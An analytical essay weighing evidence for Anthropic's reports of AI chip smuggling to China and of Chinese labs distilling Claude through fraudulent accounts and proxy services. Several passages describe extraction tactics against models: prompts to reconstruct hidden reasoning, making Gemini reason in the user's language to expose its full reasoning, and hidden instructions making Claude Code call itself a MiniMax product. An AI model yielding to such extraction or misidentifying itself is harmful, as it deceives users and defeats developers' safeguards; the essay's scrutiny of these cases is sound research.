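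Korean customs officials described the smuggled chips as communications chips. According to Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Dealer Company Smuggling 'Semiconductor IC Chips' to China Caught by Customs*, a Korean dealer arranged for a telecoms equipment maker to order more chips than it needed, then flew the surplus to China in small packages disguised as samples. The dealer sent about 96,000 chips, of which 53,000 counted as "strategic items" because of their possible use in weapons. The scheme did evade export controls, and AI chip smugglers could use the same method. But it began two years before the US restricted any AI chips, and Anthropic did not tell the Commerce Department what kind of chips these were.

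Anthropic made a more serious mistake about Singapore. It wrote that prosecutors there had alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, and cited a Reuters story of 13 March 2025. In The Edge Malaysia's version of that story, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025), the prosecutors do not accuse DeepSeek of anything. They had charged three men with defrauding the server makers Dell and Supermicro by lying about where the servers would end up. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia. Local media had linked the case to DeepSeek, but Singapore's law minister declined to speculate when reporters asked him about it. The authorities had not publicly established that the servers contained restricted chips, only that they might contain Nvidia chips.

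Anthropic had therefore presented a press report about its competitor as an accusation by a foreign government. The error could easily have come from careless reading, since the story mentions both the prosecutors and DeepSeek, but it made Anthropic's case look stronger. The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* reported in 2026 that Singapore prosecutors had charged a fourth person with conspiring to mislead Dell about who would use the servers.

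The best source in the passage was "Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry", a January 2025 article in the technology news site The Information. Anthropic cited it for the claim that several smuggling operations regularly made deals worth more than $100 million. Of Anthropic's sources on smuggling cases, only this one was clearly about AI chips, but Anthropic gave it less space than it gave the Korean converters.

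### What prosecutors found

American investigators were already uncovering far better examples of smuggling. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, from December 2025, describes a scheme that ran from October 2024 to May 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and received more than $50 million from China to fund the scheme. Both Hsu and the company pleaded guilty, so the evidence of smuggling in this case does not depend on untested allegations.

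Prosecutors also charged two other men in the investigation. They said the smugglers bought chips through front companies that claimed to be supplying customers in the US or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and shipped the chips as generic computer parts, according to prosecutors.

The largest case became public in March 2026, when the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced an indictment of three people connected to Supermicro, including co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say the three sent servers with H200 and B200 chips through a Southeast Asian company to buyers in China. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself of wrongdoing.

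The servers bought in the operation during 2024 and 2025 were worth about $2.5 billion in total, according to Converge Digest, though Fortune gave that figure as the value of the smuggled chips. Prosecutors say that about $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The defendants allegedly used thousands of dummy servers to convince inspectors that the real ones were still where they should be.

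Anthropic's letter, Nvidia's reply and the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule all came during or close to those few weeks. If the indictment is right, smugglers were moving half a billion dollars' worth of AI servers to China while the two companies argued over Anthropic's claim that chips had been smuggled with live lobsters.

Prosecutors have brought several more cases since. On 1 October 2026, the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* announced charges against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a smaller plan to send chips through Thailand, where the Chinese developer Moonshot also allegedly used restricted chips.

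In *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, Faisal (2026) added up the amounts in four prosecutions filed between November 2025 and October 2026. The total appears to consist of $510 million from the Supermicro case, $300 million and $160 million from two others, and about $4 million from the fourth, which concerns a front company in Tampa, Florida. The total includes goods that the accused only tried to export, and most of the defendants have not been convicted. It leaves out any Supermicro servers diverted at other times and all schemes that investigators have not discovered, whose size cannot be determined from court cases alone.

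Even so, the $974 million in known smuggling is close to the $1 billion that Amodei thought DeepSeek's entire reported chip collection had cost, and he had guessed that smugglers could hide about that much. It is less than a tenth of the $12 billion in H20 chips that, according to Anthropic's letter, were shipped to China in 2024, when no licence was needed. But smugglers supplied more powerful chips that Chinese developers could not buy legally.

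The cases also support Anthropic's warning that Chinese firms were setting up shell companies in third countries. According to Faisal, in all four prosecutions a front company buys the hardware, the paperwork names a buyer who never receives it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends it on to China. Anthropic was therefore right about smuggling at scale, although its most memorable examples were unrelated to smuggling on that scale.

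After the Supermicro indictment, Nvidia told Al Jazeera that "strict compliance" was a priority, as quoted in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026). The company also said it was working with customers and the government on compliance.

That position became harder to defend in August 2026, when prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over the illegal sale of 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers to Chinese customers and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure". China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports. The charges do not show that the company knew. But in October, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) said that US officials had reportedly found gaps in the company's due diligence over smuggling. Nvidia's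 customers and at least one of its staff are now accused of the kind of smuggling that Anthropic warned about.

### Did officials learn anything new?

Anthropic's letter probably told officials little about chip smuggling that they didn't already know. It went to the department that enforces the chip rules. BIS has its own investigators, who worked with the FBI and Homeland Security on the Houston case. Every smuggling case in the letter had already appeared in the press. The Reuters story the letter cited on Singapore mentioned that the US was investigating whether DeepSeek had used banned chips. The House China committee had published a chapter on DeepSeek's chips two weeks before Anthropic wrote.

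The Diffusion Rule let buyers in most countries order up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, and Anthropic pointed out that a smuggler could place many orders just below this limit. That warning is sensible and does not depend on any of the anecdotes, but BIS wrote the limit and may well have thought of the problem already.

The letter probably mattered more as a show of support. Nvidia and Microsoft were lobbying against the rule, and Combs noted that Anthropic's support for it stood out in the technology industry. Officials who wanted to keep the rule could now point to an American AI company that agreed with them.

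Anthropic's smuggling warnings are therefore weak evidence on whether developers disclose information selectively, because nothing Anthropic submitted suggests that it had private knowledge of smuggling to reveal or withhold. The warnings do show that Anthropic was keen to collect material against Chinese labs in support of a policy it wanted, and that it did not check this material carefully.

In the same letter, Anthropic told the Commerce Department that American AI developers could not get enough chips. It must have known a good deal about this from buying and renting chips itself. But it cited a news story about Elon Musk begging Nvidia for chips over a sushi dinner, and a social media post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, instead of describing its own experience.

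## What did Anthropic report about Chinese companies distilling Claude?

Anthropic's accusations about distillation come from its own records, unlike its warnings about smuggled chips, which relied on other people's reporting. The accusations are also much more specific than OpenAI's. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures for three Chinese companies, and in June it wrote to senators about a fourth, the technology and e-commerce company Alibaba.

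### The February 2026 post

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic announced on its website that the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it was sharing technical details of the traffic with "relevant authorities", which it did not name.

Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. MiniMax therefore accounted for almost four fifths of the total, Moonshot for about a fifth, and DeepSeek for about 1%. But DeepSeek was the best known of the three, and four months after the accusations, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters story, attributed the alleged campaign to DeepSeek "and two other Chinese AI labs".

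Even a small number of exchanges can be valuable, and DeepSeek's prompts look the most carefully designed of the three. Besides having Claude grade answers, DeepSeek gave it completed answers and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind them step by step. This wouldn't reveal Claude's actual hidden reasoning, but a plausible reconstruction is still useful for training. DeepSeek also had Claude produce "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

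Moonshot was more interested in agentic work, in which a model uses tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code to carry out a task over many steps. According to Anthropic, it also sought Claude's abilities in coding, data analysis, operating a computer and interpreting images. Later it tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding and on getting a model to coordinate several tools. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

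Anthropic did not give start or end dates for any of these campaigns, so outsiders cannot work out a daily rate or how long Anthropic waited before reporting them. It had certainly known about MiniMax's campaign for some time, since it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training and wrote that it had followed the process "from data generation through to model launch". It may have told the authorities before it told the public.

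Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic alleged violations of "corporate law", but the sentence Fortune quoted from Anthropic's post mentions only the company's terms of service and regional restrictions.

### How Anthropic linked the traffic to the companies

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions but described different evidence for each. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the technical data attached to each request. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used metadata and evidence from the infrastructure behind the traffic, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans.

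A link to a named employee is better evidence than a link to a Chinese internet address, which thousands of people might share. But Anthropic did not explain which details matched, and a work email address would be much more convincing than a common surname and a city. It gave the least evidence of this kind for MiniMax, mentioning no individuals there, although it attributed almost four fifths of the traffic to that company.

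Anthropic wrote that Moonshot used "hundreds" of the 24,000 accounts in its headline, which leaves more than 20,000 to explain. If the 24,000 include the proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts, most of them belonged to a reseller that also served unrelated customers. Anthropic may have separated the companies' exchanges from other customers' before counting them, but it did not say how.

### The June 2026 letter about Alibaba

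Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter dated 10 June 2026 to Senators Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat. The company wrote that operators "affiliated with Alibaba and Alibaba Qwen, Alibaba's AI lab" had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. According to Freifeld, the committee was about to hold a hearing on AI. The Edge Singapore reported that other senators and White House officials also received the letter.

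Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic calling this "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date". The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* opens with a slightly broader claim, that it was the largest yet against any US AI company. Anthropic could not know that from its own records.

This time Anthropic gave dates for the activity, 22 April to 5 June. Over those 45 days, there were about 640,000 exchanges a day on average, or seven a second. Divided among 25,000 accounts, that is only about 26 exchanges per account per day, and a person using Claude at work could easily send 26 prompts in a morning. A distiller would want so many accounts because a typical one might not stand out, even when the total is enormous.

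Anthropic closes the accounts it catches, and the proxy services open new ones, so few of the 25,000 were probably active for the whole period. If the average account lasted nine days, about 5,000 were active at any time, and each sent about 128 prompts a day. Some may have sent thousands while others were held in reserve. According to The Next Web, the operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, where one task can take dozens of steps. If each step counts as an exchange and a task takes 50 of them, 28.8 million exchanges amount to 576,000 tasks, which would still be a very large training set.

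Anthropic reported quickly, writing to the senators five days after the last activity it described and 49 days after the first, though it is unknown when Anthropic detected the activity. The public learned of the letter on 24 June, when the Financial Times reported on it, according to RANE (2026). Reuters and Bloomberg also saw copies.

Anthropic had other reasons to write when it did. The Pentagon had added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, two days before the letter's date, and Anthropic cited the listing. It also pointed out that the campaign took place after the White House promised in April to act against distillation. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling the campaign "brazen" for this reason. Anthropic warned that such campaigns would help China's army and speed up Chinese companies' progress towards the hacking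 abilities of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. It asked Congress for help, including tighter controls on computing power.

These warnings are predictions about what Alibaba or the Chinese government might do with the results, and Anthropic cannot confirm them from its logs. The link to Alibaba is also vaguer than some of the links reported in February. "Affiliated with" could describe employees, contractors or a reseller working for the company. Neither Freifeld nor The Next Web explains how Anthropic established the connection, and Anthropic's spokesperson declined to discuss specifics.

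### A much larger count in September

Three months later, Anthropic's figures for Alibaba had grown fivefold. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, covered distillation as one of seven kinds of misuse. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reports nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, including 151 million in Alibaba's. Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026) says the Alibaba exchanges took place between May and July 2026.

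That period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two figures should not be added. Over three months, 151 million exchanges would be about 1.6 million a day, more than two and a half times the rate in the letter. Either the traffic increased sharply after 5 June, or Anthropic later found exchanges it had missed. Either way, the 28.8 million it reported to the senators was only part of the activity. Alibaba's operators, if Anthropic identified them correctly, apparently continued for weeks after Anthropic had told the government about them.

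Anthropic also accused Zhipu and Xiaomi, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which lists them alongside Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. It is unclear how the seven labs correspond to the five campaigns. Some labs may have shared a campaign, or Anthropic may not have given a separate count for some of them.

The methods had also changed. According to ClawBeat, some labs silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude, and some bought records of other people's conversations from resellers. ClawBeat also mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model. Using either would be a crime in most countries, whether or not distillation is legal, but ClawBeat does not make clear whether the labs or the proxy services used them.

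In the same report, Anthropic described Russian espionage, criminal gangs and paid political propaganda. Exposing these hurt none of its competitors, so commercial rivalry cannot be its only reason for publishing what it finds in its logs. The distillation figures were also unflattering to Anthropic, which had banned Chinese companies from using Claude and then counted nearly 200 million exchanges with them.

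### What Google and OpenAI reported

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's memo, reported that Google had disrupted frequent attempts to clone its Gemini models. It described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning, but the people behind this campaign tried to get the full reasoning by instructing the model to think in the same language as the user's question. Google inferred from the range of questions that they wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

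Google attributed these attempts to "researchers and private sector companies globally" and did not name a single company or country, though in the same report it named several China-based hacking groups that had misused Gemini, including APT31. Google may have been unable to identify the distillers, or may have chosen not to. Uren later wrote that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all accused Chinese companies in February, but Google's report does not support this.

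Google also presented the problem as less alarming than Anthropic did. It said that its systems had recognised the campaign as it happened and protected Gemini's full reasoning, and that distillation mainly threatens the companies that develop and sell models, not ordinary users. It advised those companies to monitor their traffic. Anthropic called the same kind of activity a national security risk that no company could solve alone.

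| Report | Whom it accuses | Exchanges | Accounts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, 12 February 2026 | Researchers and companies worldwide, none named | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign | No figure | 2025 |
| OpenAI's memo, 12 February 2026 | DeepSeek, and other Chinese developers and university labs without names | No figure | No figure | "Ongoing" |
| Anthropic, 23 February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | No dates |
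| Anthropic's letter, 10 June 2026 | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |

Anthropic's reports are the most specific, which makes them somewhat more credible than OpenAI's memo. Precise accusations are riskier to make because the accused company knows whether they are true. For example, Anthropic said that MiniMax switched half its traffic to a new model within a day, and MiniMax could embarrass Anthropic if that were false. The companies that OpenAI didn't name could not challenge its claims in this way.

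However, outsiders cannot check Anthropic's numbers or OpenAI's descriptions. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its February post "to make the evidence available to everyone", but the post contains only conclusions, totals and one sample prompt that approximates the real ones. To check the numbers, an independent researcher would need at least a sample of the actual prompts, with their times and account details.

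### The companies' replies

Alibaba has not answered the accusation in any detail. It did not immediately respond to Reuters, and The Next Web reported that it had no comment. It had also not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek do not appear to have replied publicly to the February post.

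The companies' silence is not much evidence of guilt. Alibaba was suing the Pentagon over the military list at the time, and its lawyers may well have advised it not to discuss a related charge. Even a company that said its engineers were only using Claude to write code would be admitting that it had broken Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers.

Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, in place of a reply from Alibaba. Tian accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and called distillation a widely used industry technique. Neither point addresses whether Alibaba's operators opened 25,000 fraudulent accounts, though Tian may be right about Anthropic's motives, and Anthropic agrees that distillation is common.

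### Could it have been ordinary use?

The accused companies' staff may have been using Claude for everyday work, or testing it against their own models. That would be a stronger defence, but none of the companies seems to have made it.

Many people in China use Claude for ordinary purposes. Uren describes a grey market whose customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, some of whom pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Employees of AI companies presumably want a good coding assistant as much as other programmers do. The volume of traffic does not rule out ordinary use by these employees. If a programmer using an agentic tool makes 200 exchanges a day, 3,200 programmers would produce all 640,000 that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators. Alibaba has tens of thousands of employees. MiniMax's sudden switch to the new Claude model also fits ordinary use quite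 well, because programmers often try a better model the day it comes out.

Testing could account for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges. Developers routinely compare their models with competitors' on standard sets of tasks. A test with 500 programming tasks of 50 steps each takes 25,000 exchanges, so running it six times would produce DeepSeek's total. The grading might also have been part of a test, since a developer can use a strong model to grade its own model's answers without training on the grades.

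The content of the prompts is harder to explain as ordinary work or testing. Someone fixing a bug or measuring Claude's performance has no reason to ask it to invent the reasoning behind a finished answer. The "censorship-safe" rewrites also look like training material, and ordinary work is more varied than the repetitive, coordinated prompts Anthropic found. If Anthropic described the prompts accurately, at least some of the traffic was distillation. But it did not say what proportion of the 16 million exchanges, or of Alibaba's 28.8 million, fitted these patterns.

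Ordinary use of Claude can also lead to distillation later. Uren reports that proxy services keep records of their customers' prompts and Claude's answers, and sell them to Chinese model makers as training data. The help a student in Shanghai gets with an essay could therefore end up training a competitor's model. A Chinese lab that secretly uses Claude to answer a customer's request also gets a possible training example.

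Anthropic's counts could therefore be too high if they include employees' everyday coding or unrelated customers of the same proxy service. They could be too low if the labs also bought records of conversations that Anthropic had attributed to ordinary users.

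## How strong is the evidence that distillation built the Chinese models?

People who say that Chinese companies built their AI by copying American AI usually make three claims: that the companies obtained outputs from American models against the owners' rules, that they trained their own models on those outputs, and that this training explains much of their models' quality. The companies almost certainly broke the rules to get the outputs, and very probably trained on some of them. But nobody has published good evidence that distillation is the main reason their models are good.

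None of these claims implies the next. A lab could open thousands of fraudulent accounts because its programmers want a good coding assistant, and train on none of the answers. It could also train on millions of answers and gain very little. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped to train open American models, similarly objects that American developers say "distillation", a general training technique, when their actual complaint is that someone has jailbroken their API. He treats how much distillation helps as a separate debate (Lambert, 2026).

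### What would count as proof

Account and payment records can prove improper access. The American developers have described such records but haven't published them. There is also evidence of improper access from other sources, because the grey market that supplies Chinese customers operates fairly openly. Lawfare reports that proxy services collect free sign-up credits in bulk and split one premium subscription among several users.

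The same records contain little evidence about training, which happens on the Chinese company's own machines. Proof would have to come from its training data, its internal messages, an employee willing to talk, or a trace in the finished model. Even a lab that meant to train on Claude's answers might not have received them. Lawfare notes that some proxy services charge for a leading American model but secretly send the request to a cheaper or open-weight one.

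To prove that distillation explains a model's quality, someone would have to train the model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, and compare the results. AI developers routinely run such experiments on smaller models. The accused companies could run one, but they have no reason to publish the results, and no outsider has the data needed to run it.

### Looking for traces in the finished model

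Models sometimes misidentify themselves. Sina's *美财长污蔑中国AI模型窃取美国模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on a 3 October Axios interview, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Moonshot's Kimi thinks it is Claude. Bessent also called "industrial-scale distillation" a euphemism for stealing American models.

Like V3 calling itself ChatGPT, this is weak evidence because the model may have picked up the name from chatbot conversations on the web. That explanation is less convincing for Claude, which has had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so presumably fewer of its conversations are online.

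Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks the cause is usually deliberate. Developers use distilled text mainly in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a pre-trained model to reproduce many worked examples word by word. The model learns phrases that recur in the examples, and these can include "I'm Claude". Lambert argues that the examples would probably contain such phrases only if the developer had extracted Claude's reasoning along with its answers. If so, Kimi's mistake is better evidence than V3's, though Moonshot might still have bought the conversations from someone else.

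A model that gives its own name correctly may still have been distilled from Claude, because a careful developer would delete every line that mentions Claude before training. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used hidden instructions to try to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, identify itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies do not say why, but one possible reason is that conversations in which Claude calls itself MiniMax need less cleaning before training.

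Researchers can also test for distillation statistically. They might send the same few thousand prompts to several models and measure how often the suspected student uses the same words or makes the same mistakes as the suspected teacher. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence than shared right answers, since 17 times 24 has one correct answer but many wrong ones. Another method is to train a classifier on text from known models, then see which model it attributes the suspected student's text to.

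It is hard to find a fair comparison for these tests. Researchers can't tell whether two models are suspiciously similar unless they know how similar the models would be without distillation, and practically every large model since 2023 was trained on a lot of text by ChatGPT. Two models may also be similar because both were trained on the outputs of the same third model, or on the same human-written data. In April 2026, Toner told senators that hackers had just taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. A company that trained on that data might produce a model resembling the American ones without ever prompting them.

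A watermark would be much better evidence, and Bessent has mentioned "watermarks" too. In AI, the word normally means a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In one common design, the developer uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary into two halves, then nudges the model towards one half. About 50% of the words in ordinary text come from that half, while in watermarked text the share might be 65%.

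A student trained on enough watermarked text picks up some of the bias. Suppose the developer examines 10,000 words from a Chinese model and finds 5,200 from the favoured half, where chance predicts 5,000. Treating the words as independent, the difference in standard deviations is

$$z = \frac{5200 - 5000}{\sqrt{10000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} = 4$$

A result this high would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests. But it would not show how the student model got the text, because customers also post watermarked answers on the web. To rule that out, the developer could use a separate key only for accounts it suspects. If that key's pattern later turned up in Kimi, it would be strong evidence that Moonshot had used the accounts and trained on the answers.

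Neither Bessent nor any American developer appears to have published such a test of a Chinese model. Bessent may have seen one, or may have used "watermarks" loosely to mean things like Kimi calling itself Claude.

### The advisory of September 2026

The US government made its most detailed accusations on 8 September 2026, in the joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accused six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is also known as Zhipu. They wrote that these companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

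The agencies also named which American models had supposedly helped to train which Chinese ones. They say, for example, that StepFun used several Claude and GPT-5 models to improve the coding of its Step 4 model, and that MiniMax used Claude and Gemini models for M2. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies therefore make all three claims, but the dates they give are not quite consistent.

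The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed.

| When the American company released it | Models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| Before R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| February to July 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Grok 4 |
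| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| Late September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Unclear, because OpenAI sold no models under exactly these names | "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" |

Most of this has an innocent explanation. The agencies probably meant the whole R1 and V3 series, since DeepSeek kept those names for later versions. *On Kimi K3* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists an R1 update from May 2025 along with V3.1 and V3.2. But this doesn't explain Claude Sonnet 4.5, which nobody outside Anthropic could have been distilling on a large scale in mid-2025, so either the period or the list is wrong.

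The dates matter most for the original R1, which caused the panic. OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek employees had extracted its models' reasoning. In late 2024 that would most likely have meant o1's reasoning, but o1 is not on the list. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, and at most three or four of the twelve models were available when DeepSeek trained it. DeepSeek may well have distilled those, but the list provides almost no further evidence that it did so on a scale that would change the training cost.

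The list for Moonshot also contains errors. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models on it, but two of them, Nano Banana and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, are the same model under different names. OpenAI released another, GPT-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use it, so Moonshot needed no fraudulent account to get its outputs. These small errors don't show that the main accusation is wrong, but they do suggest that nobody who knew the products well had checked the document.

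The agencies cite the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication as evidence that distillation is the core of the companies' work. But the amount of data the companies collected doesn't show how much their models improved, and the agencies estimate neither that improvement nor the share of any model's training data that came from distillation.

It is hard to say how much the agencies knew independently. Some of what they wrote closely follows Anthropic's February post, including the descriptions of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek asking a model to explain the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies also rely on "industry disclosures" for the proxy networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts.

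Other details are harder to get from an American developer's logs. The agencies say that StepFun spread its sessions over a pool of employee accounts, and that Chinese companies run central software that picks the cheapest route to each American model and strips out identifying data. They also say which Chinese model each set of outputs went into. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and would not reveal its methods in a public document, so it may have intelligence from inside the companies. But the agencies could also have pooled the records of several American developers and inferred the rest.

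ASIS International reports that the White House planned to tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts, so a developer's later claims may rest partly on what officials told it.

The agencies' only statement about Beijing's role was that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". In February Anthropic had noted no evidence of direct government coordination, according to Particle News' *Anthropic alleges DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax ran 24,000 fake accounts*. Both statements can be true, because a government can know about campaigns without organising them. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on the country's AI development.

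In the advisory, the agencies also say that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development, which is a point in the companies' favour. This broke Anthropic's rules, but it is ordinary use, and it makes it more likely that some of the 13 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to MiniMax came from programmers at work.

### Did Claude Fable 5 build Kimi K3?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. On several tests it came close to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected China to produce a model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

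On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable on a large scale to build K3. According to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026), he also wrote that Moonshot had obtained servers containing GB300s, which are among Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot denied the accusation. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that Kratsios gave no evidence that any of Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

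Two AI researchers, Braden Hancock and Nathan Lambert, objected that there had hardly been time for distillation. Fable had been widely available for only about two weeks when K3 came out. Before that, the US government had temporarily put export controls on Fable after researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards. Lawfare says these controls effectively stopped everyone from using the model.

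Two weeks is long enough to collect the data. Moonshot could have made 9 million exchanges in that time at the rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba's operators, which was 640,000 a day. Lambert estimates that a typical fine-tuning dataset has around a million prompts.

It is also long enough to train on them. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each token and each parameter in use. Mowshowitz estimates that K3 uses about 50 billion of its parameters at a time. If the fine-tuning set contained 20 billion tokens, the total would be

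$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{10}) = 6 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. A GB300 might in practice manage about $10^{15}$ a second, so 1,000 of them would need about 6,000 seconds, or under two hours. Even if the real run were ten times slower, it would fit into a day.

But Lambert describes fine-tuning as the start of a long process, in which the developer then generates and filters more examples and improves the model with a great deal of reinforcement learning. A lab that got its first Fable outputs at the beginning of July could not have repeated all of that by the middle of the month. It could have added some Fable examples near the end, but doing so can undo what the model learned from reinforcement learning. Fable's outputs might therefore have changed K3's style or filled a few gaps without being the reason K3 is good. Lambert concludes that Fable probably had no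 effect on K3 as a teacher, although it could help later models.

Mowshowitz disagrees. He thinks distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation for K3, though far from all of it, and that Fable was probably the main source. Some early testers found K3 surprisingly bad at hacking for a model so good at programming. This may be evidence of distillation from Fable, which refuses many hacking tasks, so a model trained on its answers would see few good examples. But the tester who suggested this had noticed the same weakness in every open-weight model, and thought poor reasoning was the more likely cause. Other American models also refused such requests.

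The agencies repeated the accusation in September, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" for K3. They did not say how much data Moonshot extracted or when. Anthropic could answer the objection about timing by publishing when the Moonshot accounts first used Fable and how many exchanges they made.

Even if the objection is correct, Moonshot may still have distilled Claude. In February Anthropic had already attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to the company, and the agencies list several Claude models from 2025. Moonshot had plenty of time to train K3 on outputs from those models, so Kratsios may be right that it distilled Claude but wrong about which model it used.

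Kratsios's claim about the chips also weakens the case that distillation explains K3's quality. If Moonshot had access to GB300s, it had more computing power than outsiders assumed, and computing power is the most ordinary reason for a model to be good. K3's size is another possible explanation. Mowshowitz is not sure that K3 is much better in practice than one would expect of any Kimi model that large. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, a preliminary result put K3 exactly on the trend for Chinese models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. His concession carries some weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and had accused other Chinese developers of distillation.

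### How much does distillation help?

In its February post, Anthropic argued that people who do not know about distillation wrongly take Chinese labs' rapid progress as evidence that innovation can overcome export controls. The post's evidence, which concerns accounts and prompts, cannot establish this claim about what makes the models good.

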